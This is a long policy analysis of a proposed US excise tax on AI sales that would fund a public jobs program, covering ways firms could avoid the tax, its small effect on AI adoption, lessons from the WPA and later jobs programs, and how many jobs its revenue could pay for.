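The tax gives companies little extra reason to switch from closed models, which only their owners can run, to open-weight ones. Comparable open-weight models already cost about 90 percent less, according to Demirer and colleagues. Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year on a closed model and could do the same work with an open-weight one for $10 million. The tax would add $3 million to the $90 million the bank saves by switching. But the government would lose nearly all of its revenue from the tax on this bank. Even if the bank admitted to cutting workforce costs, the government would collect only 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000.

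Customers have been slow to take these savings, but that is changing quickly. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models handled 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although they cost six times as much as open ones on average. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading US laboratories had 23 percent of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), though their total use was still growing. OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market and makes switching unusually easy, so the shift elsewhere is probably smaller.

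Tax officials would have trouble even finding in-house models. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to keep independent counts of the tokens their customers process, but a company that runs models on its own computers has no cloud company to count them. The researchers suggest a registry of advanced chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it. A registry could show that an insurer owns 500 chips, but not whether it uses them to replace claims clerks or to look for fraud that nobody had time to investigate before. It would also miss small models, which run on ordinary office computers.

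The best evidence of the insurer's purpose would be its own documents. Managers who want to buy expensive chips usually have to estimate the savings, and a proposal to eliminate 200 clerks' jobs would prove that the insurer meant to replace workers. But once the tax depended on such proposals, lawyers would tell managers to write about speed and accuracy instead. The insurer could also install the model, let the clerks leave over the next three years, and describe the smaller staff as a separate decision. Casar's office gives no time limit for connecting a model to later job cuts.

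An honest insurer might struggle to work out how much tax it owed. If it uses one model both to process claims and to translate letters for customers who previously got no translation, only the claims work reduces its workforce costs. The Treasury would have to decide whether to tax all the tokens or only those used for claims, and the insurer's own records would probably be the only way to separate them.

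New companies are a larger gap in a tax on replacing workers. Wamhoff and colleagues ask what would happen if a new competitor used machines from the start. An insurer that opened with ten employees and an open-weight model would have no clerks to replace, so it might owe nothing. It could take customers from an older insurer that did owe the tax. The older insurer could try to avoid the tax too, by moving its claims work to a new subsidiary. Congress could instead list the kinds of work that people should do and tax machines that do it, but Wamhoff and colleagues expect lawmakers to have trouble agreeing on the wording.

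Officials may decide most of these cases are not worth pursuing. The insurer in the earlier example would owe only $20,000, which could be less than an audit would cost. Congress could make the rule much easier to enforce by taxing every company whose in-house models process more than a set number of tokens, whatever the purpose. Students and hobbyists would still owe nothing. Some companies would pay without having cut any jobs, but that is already true of customers who buy AI from providers.

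### Buying AI from a foreign provider

PolicyRisk describes the bill as covering firms that sell access to large foundation models, which would seem to include foreign firms. But the Treasury would have trouble collecting from a provider in Singapore with no American office or bank account, because there would be little to seize if it didn't pay.

For business customers, Congress could copy a good solution from Europe. When a German company buys software from an American one, the German company reports the purchase and accounts for the value-added tax itself. Congress could also refuse to let companies deduct foreign AI bills from their taxable income until someone had paid the excise. At the 21 percent corporate rate, losing the deduction on a $100 bill costs $21, so a company would be unlikely to risk it to avoid a $3 tax.

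Individuals don't deduct their chatbot subscriptions, so this would not work for them. Marketplaces could collect the tax on some purchases by individuals, as US states already require Amazon to collect sales tax on other merchants' sales. The rest would probably go untaxed, but the tax on a $20 monthly subscription would be only 60 cents.

Companies could also import work done with AI instead of importing the AI itself. An American hospital might send its billing to a contractor in the Philippines that uses a Chinese model. The hospital would be buying a billing service, and the AI sale would take place between two foreign companies. The United States could reach that sale only by taxing the AI content of imported services, which doesn't appear on invoices. Few hospitals would move their billing abroad to avoid a 3 percent tax on AI, but those that already use foreign contractors would have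 another reason to keep them.

### Hiding AI inside other products

The bill's token measure limits how much a software company can save by attributing little of a package's price to AI, but only if officials can count the tokens. Many models write out long reasoning that customers never see, and Irwin and colleagues warn that providers could misreport those hidden tokens. A provider that bills by the token has reason to report a high count to customers and a low one to the government, so auditors can compare its tax return with its invoices. Tokens used in a bundle or a free chatbot don't appear on an invoice. For cases like these, the researchers propose taxing companies on a typical number of tokens for the kind of model. They also want cloud companies to check the counts, but that check is weaker when one company, such as Google, owns both the model and the cloud.

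AI that runs on a customer's own device is harder to tax. If a phone maker includes a model that summarizes messages on the phone, the tokens never pass through the company's servers, so it may not know how much owners use the model. It earns its revenue from selling phones and doesn't charge separately for the AI. The Treasury could assign part of the phone's price to the model, but any figure would be partly a guess.

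### Moving income to affiliates

Technology companies often reduce their corporate tax by moving profits abroad. An American company can transfer its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use it. If the company earns $1 billion from US customers and pays $900 million in royalties, at most $100 million is subject to US corporate tax. Casar's tax would still be $30 million, because royalties do not reduce revenue. This is one of the strongest arguments for taxing AI sales rather than profits.

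The bill's rule on affiliate dealings leaves a gap, because a provider could charge its parent company $100 million for AI worth $1 billion. If the Treasury accepted that price, the revenue measure would yield only $3 million. The provider would instead owe $20 million under the token measure, a third less than the $30 million it would owe at a market price. The Treasury could close the gap by valuing sales to affiliates at market prices under both measures.

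Companies that cooperate closely without being legally related might fall outside the affiliate rule. For example, a cloud company that owns 20 percent of an AI provider might supply it with computing power in return for free use of its models. US income tax already counts the value of such barter as income, and Casar's tax would need to do so too.

### How far would the tax slow AI?

Casar welcomes slower adoption because it would delay layoffs, but critics consider it a reason to reject the tax. Bloomberg's editorial *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) compares slowing job losses to trying to "hold back the tide." Ostertag argues that higher costs would discourage small businesses most.

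A tax of 2 or 3 percent could hardly slow employers' adoption of AI. According to the Toulouse School of Economics, the price of AI as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, fell by about 90 percent in 16 months, or roughly 13 percent a month. At that pace, if customers paid the full tax, an employer waiting for AI to become cheap enough to replace a bookkeeper would wait about six days longer under a 3 percent tax and about four days longer under a 2 percent tax.

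Prices may not keep falling that fast, although the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold in total, according to a 2026 article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis. If prices only halved each year, a 3 percent tax would delay when they reach a given level by about 16 days. At a 12 percent rate, the benchmark for 20 percent unemployment in the earlier example, the delay would be about four weeks at the faster pace and ten weeks at the slower one.

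Some customers wouldn't see prices fall. The average price customers pay has stayed fairly flat even as the price of a given level of intelligence has dropped, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025). Many customers evidently move to better models instead of keeping the savings. They would pay 3 percent more every year, which might reduce their use a little. The estimate by Demirer and colleagues implies a drop of slightly more than 3 percent. *State of AI* (2026) suggests a drop of only about 0.2 percent, but it probably understates how much price matters because it compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better.

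Casar is right that a delay could help workers, but six days is too short to retrain a bookkeeper. The low rate also means the critics' fear is exaggerated, since a bakery that spends $200 a month on AI would pay $6 more. Gordon and Patel point out that an AI tax that raises a lot of money can do little to slow AI. At Casar's starting rates, the tax would mainly raise money. A meaningful delay would require much higher rates, and companies would then save far more by avoiding the tax. A company that spends $1 million a year on AI could save $30,000 by avoiding a 3 percent tax, which is too little to pay an engineer to run the company's own model, but it could save $300,000 by avoiding a 30 percent tax.

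### China and investment abroad

Casar's refusal to join a "race to the bottom" with China shows his priorities, but it doesn't settle whether American companies would lose business. Bray thinks any AI excise tax would hurt innovation and competitiveness. Ostertag expects investment to move abroad and notes that companies are already considering data centers in Brazil and Mexico. Michel also expects development to move offshore.

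Much depends on whether the government taxes AI that Americans buy or AI that companies produce in America. The table shows the tax on $100 of AI at a 3 percent rate, assuming each provider produces its AI in its home country.

| Sale | Tax on sales to US customers | Tax on US production |
|---|---|---|
| American provider to a Chicago customer | $3 | $3 |
| American provider to a Berlin customer | $0 | $3 |
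| Chinese provider to a Chicago customer | $3 | $0 |
| Chinese provider to a Berlin customer | $0 | $0 |

A tax on production puts American providers at a disadvantage both at home and abroad, and they can avoid it by moving their data centers to a country such as Brazil. A tax on sales to US customers treats American and foreign providers equally in each market, and they can't avoid it by moving their data centers. Britain's digital services tax works this way, so Google owes it wherever its computers are.

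Most warnings that a tax would push investment abroad, including those from Ostertag and Michel, concern taxes on production. The Tax Foundation economists Leddy quotes were criticizing plans to remove tax breaks for American data centers. These objections apply much more to the tax on computing power in Casar's op-ed than to his bill.

The tax may also apply to American companies' sales abroad, because PolicyRisk and Casar's office describe a tax on AI revenue without limiting it to American customers. If it covered an American provider's sales in Berlin, the provider would have to accept a lower profit there or charge more than its Chinese competitor. Congress could prevent this by exempting exports, as countries with a value-added tax do, but the government would lose the tax revenue from those sales.

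Even a tax on only US sales could weaken American providers somewhat, because they depend heavily on the US market. A provider that absorbed a $1.2 billion tax would have $1.2 billion less to spend on chips and research, while a Chinese company that sold mostly at home would lose almost nothing. The open-weight rule also gives a small advantage to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose models American companies can download and often use without owing tax.

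The industry has not taken a clear position on the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent tax on its token use, more than three times Casar's starting rate.

Other governments might copy the tax. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes, which fall mostly on American companies. If the United States taxed AI sales itself, it would have a weaker case against a similar French tax, and American providers could then owe such taxes in many of their foreign markets.

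## What would the jobs program do, and have such programs worked?

Casar's bill would pay states, cities, tribes, schools, nonprofits and unions to hire people for work such as child care and home building. Governments have put large numbers of people in public jobs before, sometimes within months. It is less clear how many of them would have found work anyway. Public jobs have mostly done little to help people get ordinary jobs afterwards.

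### How the money would reach workers

All the revenue from the AI tax would go into a trust fund, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the U.S. House bill. The Work Protection Administration would spend most of it on competitive grants, with officials choosing among applicants' proposals. For example, a county might ask for money to hire 40 home health aides. Casar's office lists states, cities, tribes, localities, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions as possible recipients. Ordinary companies are not on the list, so a for-profit nursing home could not apply.

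The grants would cover 17 fields, including child care, education, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. A person, not software, would have to perform each job's main duties. A newspaper couldn't take a grant for a reporter and have AI write the articles, but officials would have to decide whether a job qualifies if the reporter mainly edits AI drafts.

Each job must offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees, and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Federal law gives many workers 12 weeks of leave, but it is unpaid. The wage rule is much weaker, requiring only the applicable minimum wage. At the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, a 30-hour job could pay as little as $11,310 a year, with health insurance that might cost the employer another $8,000. According to the House's official record, the bill also cites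 the federal law on the right to form a union, so the grants may come with some protection for organizing.

The administration would give priority to permanent jobs. That makes sense for a school that needs a teacher every year, but permanent jobs need permanent funding, and the tax rate would fall whenever unemployment fell. Up to 20 percent of the fund each year could go to training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal law on job training.

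PolicyRisk describes no requirement that the people hired be unemployed, let alone that they have lost jobs to AI. Without one, the program would avoid disputes about why applicants were laid off, but a county could spend its grant hiring aides away from a private agency.

### What the WPA did

The WPA hired people directly and paid them from the federal Treasury. Local governments, called sponsors, proposed the projects and supplied part of the money and materials. Roosevelt created the agency in May 1935, and by the following February it employed about 3 million people.

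The WPA employed about 8.5 million people over eight years, according to its *Final Report on the WPA Program* (1946). Nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages at some point. Employment peaked in the year to June 1939, when it averaged well over 3 million, and fell to 271,000 in the agency's last year as war production grew. The federal government spent $10.1 billion on projects the WPA ran, and sponsors added $2.8 billion, more than a fifth of the total.

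WPA workers built or improved 651,000 miles of roads and 125,110 buildings, and laid 16,100 miles of water mains. They also served hot school lunches, ran child-health centers and taught adults to read.

| | WPA | Casar's program |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Federal government | Grant recipients |
| Who could be hired | Mostly people who qualified for relief, usually one per family | Adults, with no relief test in PolicyRisk's account |
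| Pay | $54.33 a month on average | At least the applicable minimum wage |
| Hours | 130 a month from 1939 | At least 30 a week |
| Health coverage and paid family leave | No | Yes |

The WPA deliberately paid little. In 1935, monthly wages ranged from $19 for unskilled workers in the rural South to $94 for professionals in large northern cities. Roosevelt wanted people to earn more than they would on relief but less than in a private job, so that they would leave when they could. The average monthly wage of $54.33 is worth roughly $1,300 today.

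The agency's former officials thought the relief test was a mistake. In their final report, they recommended paying public workers the usual wage for the job and hiring people without requiring them to go "on relief" first. Casar's program would drop the test but would not require the usual wage.

The officials also blamed much of the early waste on a lack of plans. Cities had few projects ready when the money arrived, so the first work crews often did whatever someone could organize quickly. Setting up the program before a crisis, as Casar urges in his op-ed, would give cities time to choose useful projects, provided they can get planning money while unemployment is low.

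Grants could be slower than federal hiring because applicants have to write proposals, wait for a decision and then recruit. But the delay depends on the kind of grant. In the 1970s the federal government distributed money for public jobs mainly by formula rather than competition, and local governments increased their federally funded workers from about 300,000 to about 750,000 in less than a year. Congress could do the same by letting the Work Protection Administration switch to a formula when unemployment jumps.

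### Discrimination, politics and make-work

Roosevelt's order setting the WPA's pay banned discrimination, but local officials chose many of the workers. Black workers held hundreds of thousands of WPA jobs, according to the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR). Officials often hired them last and gave them the lowest-paid work regardless of their skills. In parts of the South, officials also dismissed Black workers at harvest time so that cotton growers could have cheap labor.

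The rule of one job per family hurt women because officials usually treated the husband as the breadwinner. In 1938 women held about one in seven WPA jobs, and many worked in sewing rooms. Casar's program would have no such rule, and the law now bans employers from discriminating. But a program that chose mainly construction projects could still leave women out, since women hold about a tenth of construction jobs.

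In 1938 a Senate committee found that officials in several states had pressed WPA workers for votes and campaign contributions. Congress responded the next year with the Hatch Act, which still limits political activity by federal employees. *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2010) found that the timing of relief spending fits the charge that Roosevelt's administration used the money to win elections.

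With competitive grants, federal officials could not abuse the program by hiring political supporters directly, but they could favor applications from friendly states. Distributing the money by formula would leave them less choice.

Critics joked that WPA stood for "We Poke Along." The final report mentions the complaints about idle workers and poor planning but does not resolve them. The WPA's roads and schools show that much of the work was useful, but not that it was efficient. The WPA often used shovels where a private builder would have used machines, because its purpose was to employ as many people as possible. Casar would face the same choice between employment and efficiency, and the ban on letting software do a job's main duties already favors employment.

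### Did the WPA help end the Depression?

Casar wrote that the WPA "helped pull America out of the Great Depression." It did give people jobs. At the start of 1939, 12 percent of the labor force was unemployed and another 5 percent was on work relief, according to the Cato Institute. The usual historical unemployment rate, about 17 percent, includes both groups. The rate would be 12 percent under the government's current method, which counts people in public jobs as employed.

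The difference matters for Casar's goal of keeping AI from raising the unemployment rate. If AI put 5 percent of workers out of their jobs and the program hired them all, the official rate would not change, even though the economy would have lost 5 percent of its ordinary jobs.

How much credit the WPA deserves for those 5 points depends on whether its workers would otherwise have found private jobs. According to a Cato Institute essay, the economists Jonathan Kesselman and N. E. Savin tested this and concluded that few if any would have. Millions of people much like the relief workers were looking for jobs at the same time and not finding them, according to the same essay.

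In 1939, Congress ordered the WPA to dismiss most workers who had been on its projects for 18 months. The agency surveyed many of them in 23 cities and found that only about 13 percent had private jobs two to three months after being dismissed. This is good evidence that WPA jobs were not keeping most of these workers from better ones, although people who had spent 18 months on relief work may have been the hardest to place.

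Studies of local labor markets are less favorable. In *Public Relief and Private Employment in the Great Depression*, Benjamin and Wallis (1981) found no sign that federal relief reduced private employment. People moved between relief and ordinary unemployment rather than leaving private jobs for relief. But the data came from the Federal Emergency Relief Administration, which the WPA replaced. They also covered different cities at a single point in time, so Benjamin and Wallis could not follow what happened as relief grew.

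Neumann and his colleagues studied monthly figures for 44 large cities. They found that more relief spending from 1933 to 1935 led to more private jobs and higher earnings, presumably because people on relief spent the money in local shops. After 1935, more spending on work relief led to fewer private jobs, though private earnings still rose. This suggests that employers had to pay more to attract workers and so hired fewer.

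This seems odd, because millions of people were still unemployed. One explanation is that WPA work was steadier than many private jobs, and someone who left for a factory that closed a month later could not be sure of getting back into the program. A modern program with health insurance and paid leave might be even harder to leave for a low-wage private job.

Each federal dollar spent on New Deal public works and relief grants raised income in a state by 88 cents to $1.10, according to *The Impact of New Deal Spending and Lending During the Great Depression*, a research summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. The spending therefore neither added much to private activity nor took much away. A 10 percent increase in work relief was also associated with 1.5 percent less property crime, and death rates fell as well.

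Most of the recovery probably had other causes. The economist Christina Romer attributed it mainly to the growth of the money supply after the United States left the gold standard and gold flowed in from Europe. Counting relief workers as unemployed, unemployment was still about 15 percent in 1940 and fell below 5 percent only in 1942, when the country was at war. Casar's claim is fair if he means that the WPA got people through the Depression, but there is little evidence that the program did much to end it.

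The WPA could close because private employers wanted its workers back. If AI permanently takes over most office work, as Amodei fears, there may be no similar recovery, and Casar's program would have to last much longer than the WPA's eight years.

### Jobs that would have existed anyway

A jobs program adds less employment than its payroll suggests if some of the jobs would have existed without it. Economists call this displacement.

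Suppose a city was going to hire 20 school aides with its own money. It wins a grant for 30 aides, uses it to pay for 10 of the 20 it had planned, and ends up with 40 instead of 50. It has added 20 jobs, so a third of the funded jobs displaced others. The cost of each added job is:

Cost per added job = cost per funded job / (1 − share displaced)

If each aide costs $60,000, the real cost of an added job is $90,000. The city can still spend the $600,000 it saved on roads or return it to taxpayers, but Congress meant the money for jobs. In a recession, the same behavior can be useful. A city about to lay off 20 aides could use the grant to keep them, which helps employment as much as hiring 20 new people would.

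Private employers can lose workers too. If the county with the grant hires 40 aides from private agencies, the agencies can easily replace them when many people are looking for work, and total employment rises by about 40. When workers are scarce, the agencies may be unable to fill the jobs, and the county has mostly moved aides from one employer to another.

With unemployment at 4.0 percent, as in November 2026, displacement would probably be high in fields such as home care, where employers already struggle to hire. It should be much lower in the crisis Casar expects. Starting with a small program and expanding it later is therefore better than starting with a large one, and Casar's proposal would push spending in that direction because it links the tax rate to unemployment.

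### Public jobs from 1973 to the 2010s

The closest precedent for Casar's grants is the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act of 1973, under which the federal government paid local governments and nonprofits to hire unemployed people. By the spring of 1978, the program was funding about 750,000 jobs.

Displacement became the main dispute about the program. George Johnson and James Tomola compared local government payrolls with federal funding over time, and estimated that within about two years nearly every funded job replaced one that local governments would have paid for themselves. Michael Borus and Daniel Hamermesh then showed that small changes in the method produced very different estimates. A team led by Richard Nathan at the Brookings Institution sent observers to about 40 places to find out how each funded position came about. They judged that roughly a fifth of the jobs displaced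 others. The observers' figure is more believable because they looked at actual budgets, though mayors could have hidden some plans from them.

Congress tried to reduce displacement in 1976 and 1978 by limiting pay and the length of jobs, and by reserving more places for poor people who had been unemployed for a long time. These rules made it harder for cities to put laid-off police officers on the federal payroll. But cities also found the new workers less useful, because they were beginners who had to leave as soon as they had learned the work. By then newspapers had reported many cases of patronage and pointless projects, and Congress ended the public jobs in 1981 at President Reagan's request.

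The permanent, full-time jobs Casar prefers would produce work that cities value, so cities would have a reason to use the program to replace staff they would otherwise pay for themselves. The usual remedy is to require recipients to maintain their own spending on staff. Neither PolicyRisk nor Casar's office mentions such a rule. If the bill lacks one, Congress should add it, even though nobody can check a city's intentions perfectly.

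After the 2008 financial crisis, states used about $1.3 billion from an emergency welfare fund to subsidize jobs, mostly with private employers. They placed about 260,000 people before the money ran out in September 2010, roughly half of them young people in summer jobs. Anne Roder and Mark Elliott of the Economic Mobility Corporation, a research group, studied several of these programs. Nearly two-thirds of the employers they surveyed said they had created positions that would not otherwise have existed. In Florida, participants' average earnings rose by about $4,000 from the year before the program to the year after, compared with about $1,500 for eligible applicants who did not get a place. Employers chose whom to hire, though, so the participants may have been stronger candidates to begin with.

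In the 2010s, the federal government tested 13 subsidized jobs programs by choosing at random who could join, so those who could and those who couldn't were alike at the start. Most programs raised employment sharply while the subsidy lasted, but in many the gain shrank or disappeared afterwards. The participants were mainly people leaving prison, parents who owed child support, and others with little recent work. A laid-off accountant might do better after such a program, or might not need one.

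In 2018, David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber reviewed more than 200 studies of employment programs around the world and found that public jobs had little or no effect, and sometimes a negative one, on whether people had ordinary work later. Training and subsidized private jobs did better, especially after two years or more.

This result would be damaging if Casar meant the jobs to lead back to private employment, but his op-ed presents them more as a replacement for private jobs that no longer exist. On that view, the fair test is whether the work is worth its cost and whether the workers are better off while they do it.

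### Marienthal and rural India

Marienthal, a settlement in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, near Vienna, was the subject of a famous study in the 1930s after its textile factory closed. The researchers found that people without work read less, walked more slowly and lost track of time. In October 2020 the regional employment service began an experiment in the town, offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for about a year. Participants first had some weeks of preparation, then got a subsidized job with a company or a place in a new public enterprise that did work such as gardening, carpentry and renovation.

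Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner of Oxford University evaluated it in three ways. They randomly assigned 62 people to an early or a late group, compared participants with similar unemployed people elsewhere, and compared the town with a weighted average of similar towns. Participants had more income, more structure in their days and more social contact, and felt more valued. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the town nearly vanished, and short-term unemployment did not rise, which suggests that the program displaced few other workers. Each place cost about 30,000 euros a year, roughly what the authorities estimated they would spend on a long-term unemployed person anyway.

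The results on people's well-being are encouraging. They are much weaker evidence of how a national program would work, because a town can find useful tasks for a hundred people without affecting anyone's wages.

India's rural employment guarantee was large enough to do so. From 2006 it promised every rural household up to 100 days a year of manual work at a set wage, and about 50 million households took part in a typical year. (India replaced it in December 2025 with a scheme that promises 125 days.) Clément Imbert and John Papp compared districts that got the program early with those that got it later, and found that public work largely replaced private work and that private wages rose.

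Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar found more hopeful results in a randomized experiment in Andhra Pradesh, where some areas got a better payment system for the program before others. Poor households in the areas that got it first earned 14 percent more, and 86 percent of the gain came from outside the program. Private employment and wages both rose. The researchers argue that a few landowners had dominated local hiring and kept pay low, and that a dependable alternative forced them to offer more.

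The same thing could happen in an American town where one hospital group employs most of the care workers, but it is less likely in a large city with hundreds of employers. In both countries, a public job sets a floor under what private employers can offer. Whether that reduces private employment depends on how much more those employers can afford to pay.

### Would office workers take jobs in construction and care?

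The jobs would suit some displaced workers, but they are a poor match for many of the people AI seems most likely to displace. According to federal figures, median pay in May 2024 was about $35,000 for home health and personal care aides, $46,000 for construction laborers, $43,000 for customer service representatives, and $82,000 for accountants. A call center worker who was willing and able to do construction work could earn slightly more. An accountant would lose almost half their salary as a construction laborer and more than half as a care aide.

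Training is a bigger obstacle for some jobs than for others. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for many home health aides, while an electrician usually needs a four- or five-year apprenticeship. A 58-year-old bookkeeper with a bad back can't lay pipe, and some people would be bad at caring for a frail stranger even if they needed the money.

The WPA had the same problem, and partly solved it by creating office and professional work. Its final report describes service projects that used the training of jobless white-collar workers, and its arts programs alone employed about 40,000 people at their height. Casar's 17 fields would allow similar jobs. Former programmers could teach computing in schools, laid-off marketers could write for local newspapers, and accountants could keep the books of nonprofits that win grants. The rule that a person must do the main duties would matter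 most in these jobs, because AI can do them.

Recent graduates may be the easiest group to place. They have no earlier salary to compare with the program's pay, and they could spend a year tutoring or working on a conservation crew without interrupting an established career. Researchers have also found the clearest signs of harm from AI in this group. But many may have taken other work, so the program would have to look for them without waiting for the unemployment rate to rise.

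Location may make office workers easier to help than laid-off factory workers. Equitable Growth (2026) expects that AI may spread job losses more widely across the country than past disruptions did. Schools, clinics and local governments exist everywhere, so most people could find a grant employer without moving. But competitive grants would fund the jobs that applicants propose, so a city with 2,000 laid-off clerks might win money for 200 bricklayers. Officials could reduce these mismatches by scoring each proposal partly on whether local unemployed people could do the work.

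### Is training alone inadequate?

Casar told DealBook that "the sole focus on job training" discouraged him, according to TaxProf Blog. His argument is strongest if there are too few jobs, because training changes who gets a job more than how many jobs there are. If 100 people compete for 60 openings, training 20 of them well may only help those 20 get hired ahead of the others.

Bruno Crépon and colleagues studied a program in France that offered job-search help, not training. They randomly varied the share of young, educated job seekers who got help across 235 areas. Those who got it found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who did not, and the gains faded within about a year. The harm to others was greater where jobs were scarce.

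The main American experience with retraining displaced workers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) examines. From 1962 until Congress let it lapse in 2022, the program offered training and income support to people who lost their jobs because of imports. A federal evaluation published in 2012 found that participants still earned less after four years than similar people who had not taken part. Many had spent up to two of those years in class.

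The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared laid-off workers who qualified with those who didn't. Federal investigators decided which groups qualified, and some approved far more petitions than others, so for many workers the outcome was close to luck. Those who qualified earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. This result is more reliable than the earlier one because chance made the two groups similar and Hyman followed them for much longer.

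Some job training raises earnings substantially. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of programs that train people for a particular industry, with advice from employers on what to teach, and found earnings gains of about 12 to 34 percent. One of the longest-running programs of this kind, Project QUEST, is in San Antonio, part of which Casar represents. It trains low-income adults, mainly for health care jobs. Nine years after a randomized trial of the program began, participants were earning about $5,000 a year more than applicants who were not admitted.

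However, these programs choose their students carefully and lead to jobs that employers already want to fill. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* questions whether training and support could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive faster or are more severe than those of earlier technologies. Choosing what to teach is also difficult, since a two-year course in medical coding is a bad investment if AI can do the work before the student graduates.

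Anthropic largely agrees with Casar about the extreme case. In its June framework, it warns that retraining and job matching may not be enough to restore full employment if AI can replace human labor across most of the economy. Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama and helped Casar announce the bill, argues in *On AI* (2026) that full employment should be the goal if AI causes major job loss.

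Casar is therefore right about mass unemployment, but the case for training is stronger now. In mid-2026 there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and good training can move someone into a job that would otherwise stay empty. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* favors targeted measures over sweeping ones because it expects AI to affect some workers much more than others. The bill limits training to 20 percent of the fund, which is too little when unemployment is low. A limit that started at, say, half the fund and fell as unemployment rose would fit the evidence better and save money for public jobs until more people needed them.

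## How much would the tax raise, and how many jobs would that fund?

At its starting rate of 3 percent, the tax would raise $3 billion a year for every $100 billion of taxable AI revenue. That would pay for 37,500 jobs at $80,000 each. If the unemployment rate rises by one percentage point, about 1.7 million more Americans are out of work, and hiring all of them would cost $136 billion a year. For a 3 percent tax to raise that much, AI companies would need about $4.5 trillion of taxable revenue, roughly a seventh the size of the US economy.

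### Estimates for this tax and others

No official or independent estimate of the tax's revenue appears to be public. Casar's office gave none when it announced the bill, and neither Osmonbekov nor Leddy reports one. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation produces the official estimates for tax bills but doesn't publish one for every bill introduced.

Supporters of other AI taxes have estimated how much those taxes would raise. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon projects that her proposed tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity large data centers use would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy. The investor Mark Cuban suggested charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens and guessed that this would raise about $10 billion a year at first, according to Shark Tank Blog's *Mark Cuban Wants to Tax Every AI Token*.

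Cuban's figure implies that providers would owe tax on at least 20 quadrillion tokens a year. The figure is a poor guide to what Casar's tax would raise because the rates are different. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens would add 10 percent to the price of a model that sells for $5 per million and double the price of one that sells for 50 cents. Casar's 3 percent tax would need about $333 billion of AI revenue to raise the same $10 billion.

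An official estimate would probably also show the government gaining less than the tax brings in. A company that pays an excise has less left for profits and wages, so the Joint Committee normally assumes that income and payroll tax revenue falls by a fifth to a quarter of what the excise raises. A $3 billion tax would then improve the federal budget by about $2.3 billion. The jobs fund would still get the full $3 billion, so the rest of the government would have about $700 million less.

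### Which AI sales would count?

No company reports its revenue by the bill's definition, so any estimate has to assume a figure. The calculations here use $100 billion as a low figure and $1 trillion as a high one. Both are round numbers chosen to show the range, not measures of current sales.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the easiest companies to classify, because they mainly sell access to their own models. The main doubt is whether their sales to foreign customers count.

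Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to models, but they rent out computers as well. The bill does not tax computing power, such as the chips a company rents from Amazon to train its own model. Google and Microsoft also include AI in search engines and office software without pricing it separately. Meta's AI revenue is even harder to isolate, since Meta earns most of its money from advertising. AI that helps choose which advertisement to show can bring in a great deal of revenue without Meta selling any AI. The bill's token measure might reach some of this use, but only if the system that chooses the advertisements counts as a foundation model.

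Adding up the AI revenue that companies announce could also count the same money twice. When Microsoft sells a customer access to an OpenAI model and shares the payment with OpenAI, both companies may report it as AI revenue.

Much of the profit from AI comes from businesses that the tax would barely apply to. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earn large profits from the infrastructure behind AI and from products that distribute it. Together they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. That is 25 times the $3 billion that Casar's 3 percent tax would raise from $100 billion of AI sales.

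### What would each job cost?

The $80,000 figure is an assumption too. It would cover a salary of $50,000, the employer's payroll tax of $3,825 and perhaps $8,000 for health insurance. That leaves about $18,000 for supervisors, materials and replacements for workers on paid leave. A tutoring program might need less, while a program that builds houses would need much more.

The program could create more jobs by paying less. A 30-hour job at the federal minimum wage would cost about $20,000 a year with payroll tax and health insurance, so $3 billion could fund nearly 150,000 of them. But many states have much higher minimum wages, and few experienced office workers would want a job that paid so little.

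If officials spent 20 percent of the money on training, the most the bill allows, $3 billion would fund 30,000 jobs instead of 37,500. If a fifth of those 30,000 jobs would have existed anyway, the program would add only 24,000.

The government would get some of its money back. On a $50,000 salary, it would collect $7,650 in payroll tax from the employer and worker combined, and perhaps $4,000 in income tax. It would also save on unemployment benefits. The net cost to taxpayers would therefore be below $70,000 a job, but the savings would go to Social Security, Medicare and the general budget, so the jobs fund could not use them to hire more people.

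### Jobs at 5, 10 and 20 percent unemployment

The basic calculation is:

Jobs funded = taxable AI revenue × tax rate / yearly cost of a job

Above 5 percent, the table uses the earlier benchmark rates, which rise in proportion to U-4, instead of the bill's formula. It leaves out training, tax avoidance and jobs that would have existed anyway. The extra unemployed are the number of people out of work above 5 percent of a labor force of 170 million.

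| U-4 | Revenue rate | Extra unemployed | Jobs funded if AI revenue is $100 billion | Jobs funded if AI revenue is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | None | 37,500 | 375,000 |
| 10% | 6% | 8.5 million | 75,000 | 750,000 |
| 20% | 12% | 25.5 million | 150,000 | 1.5 million |

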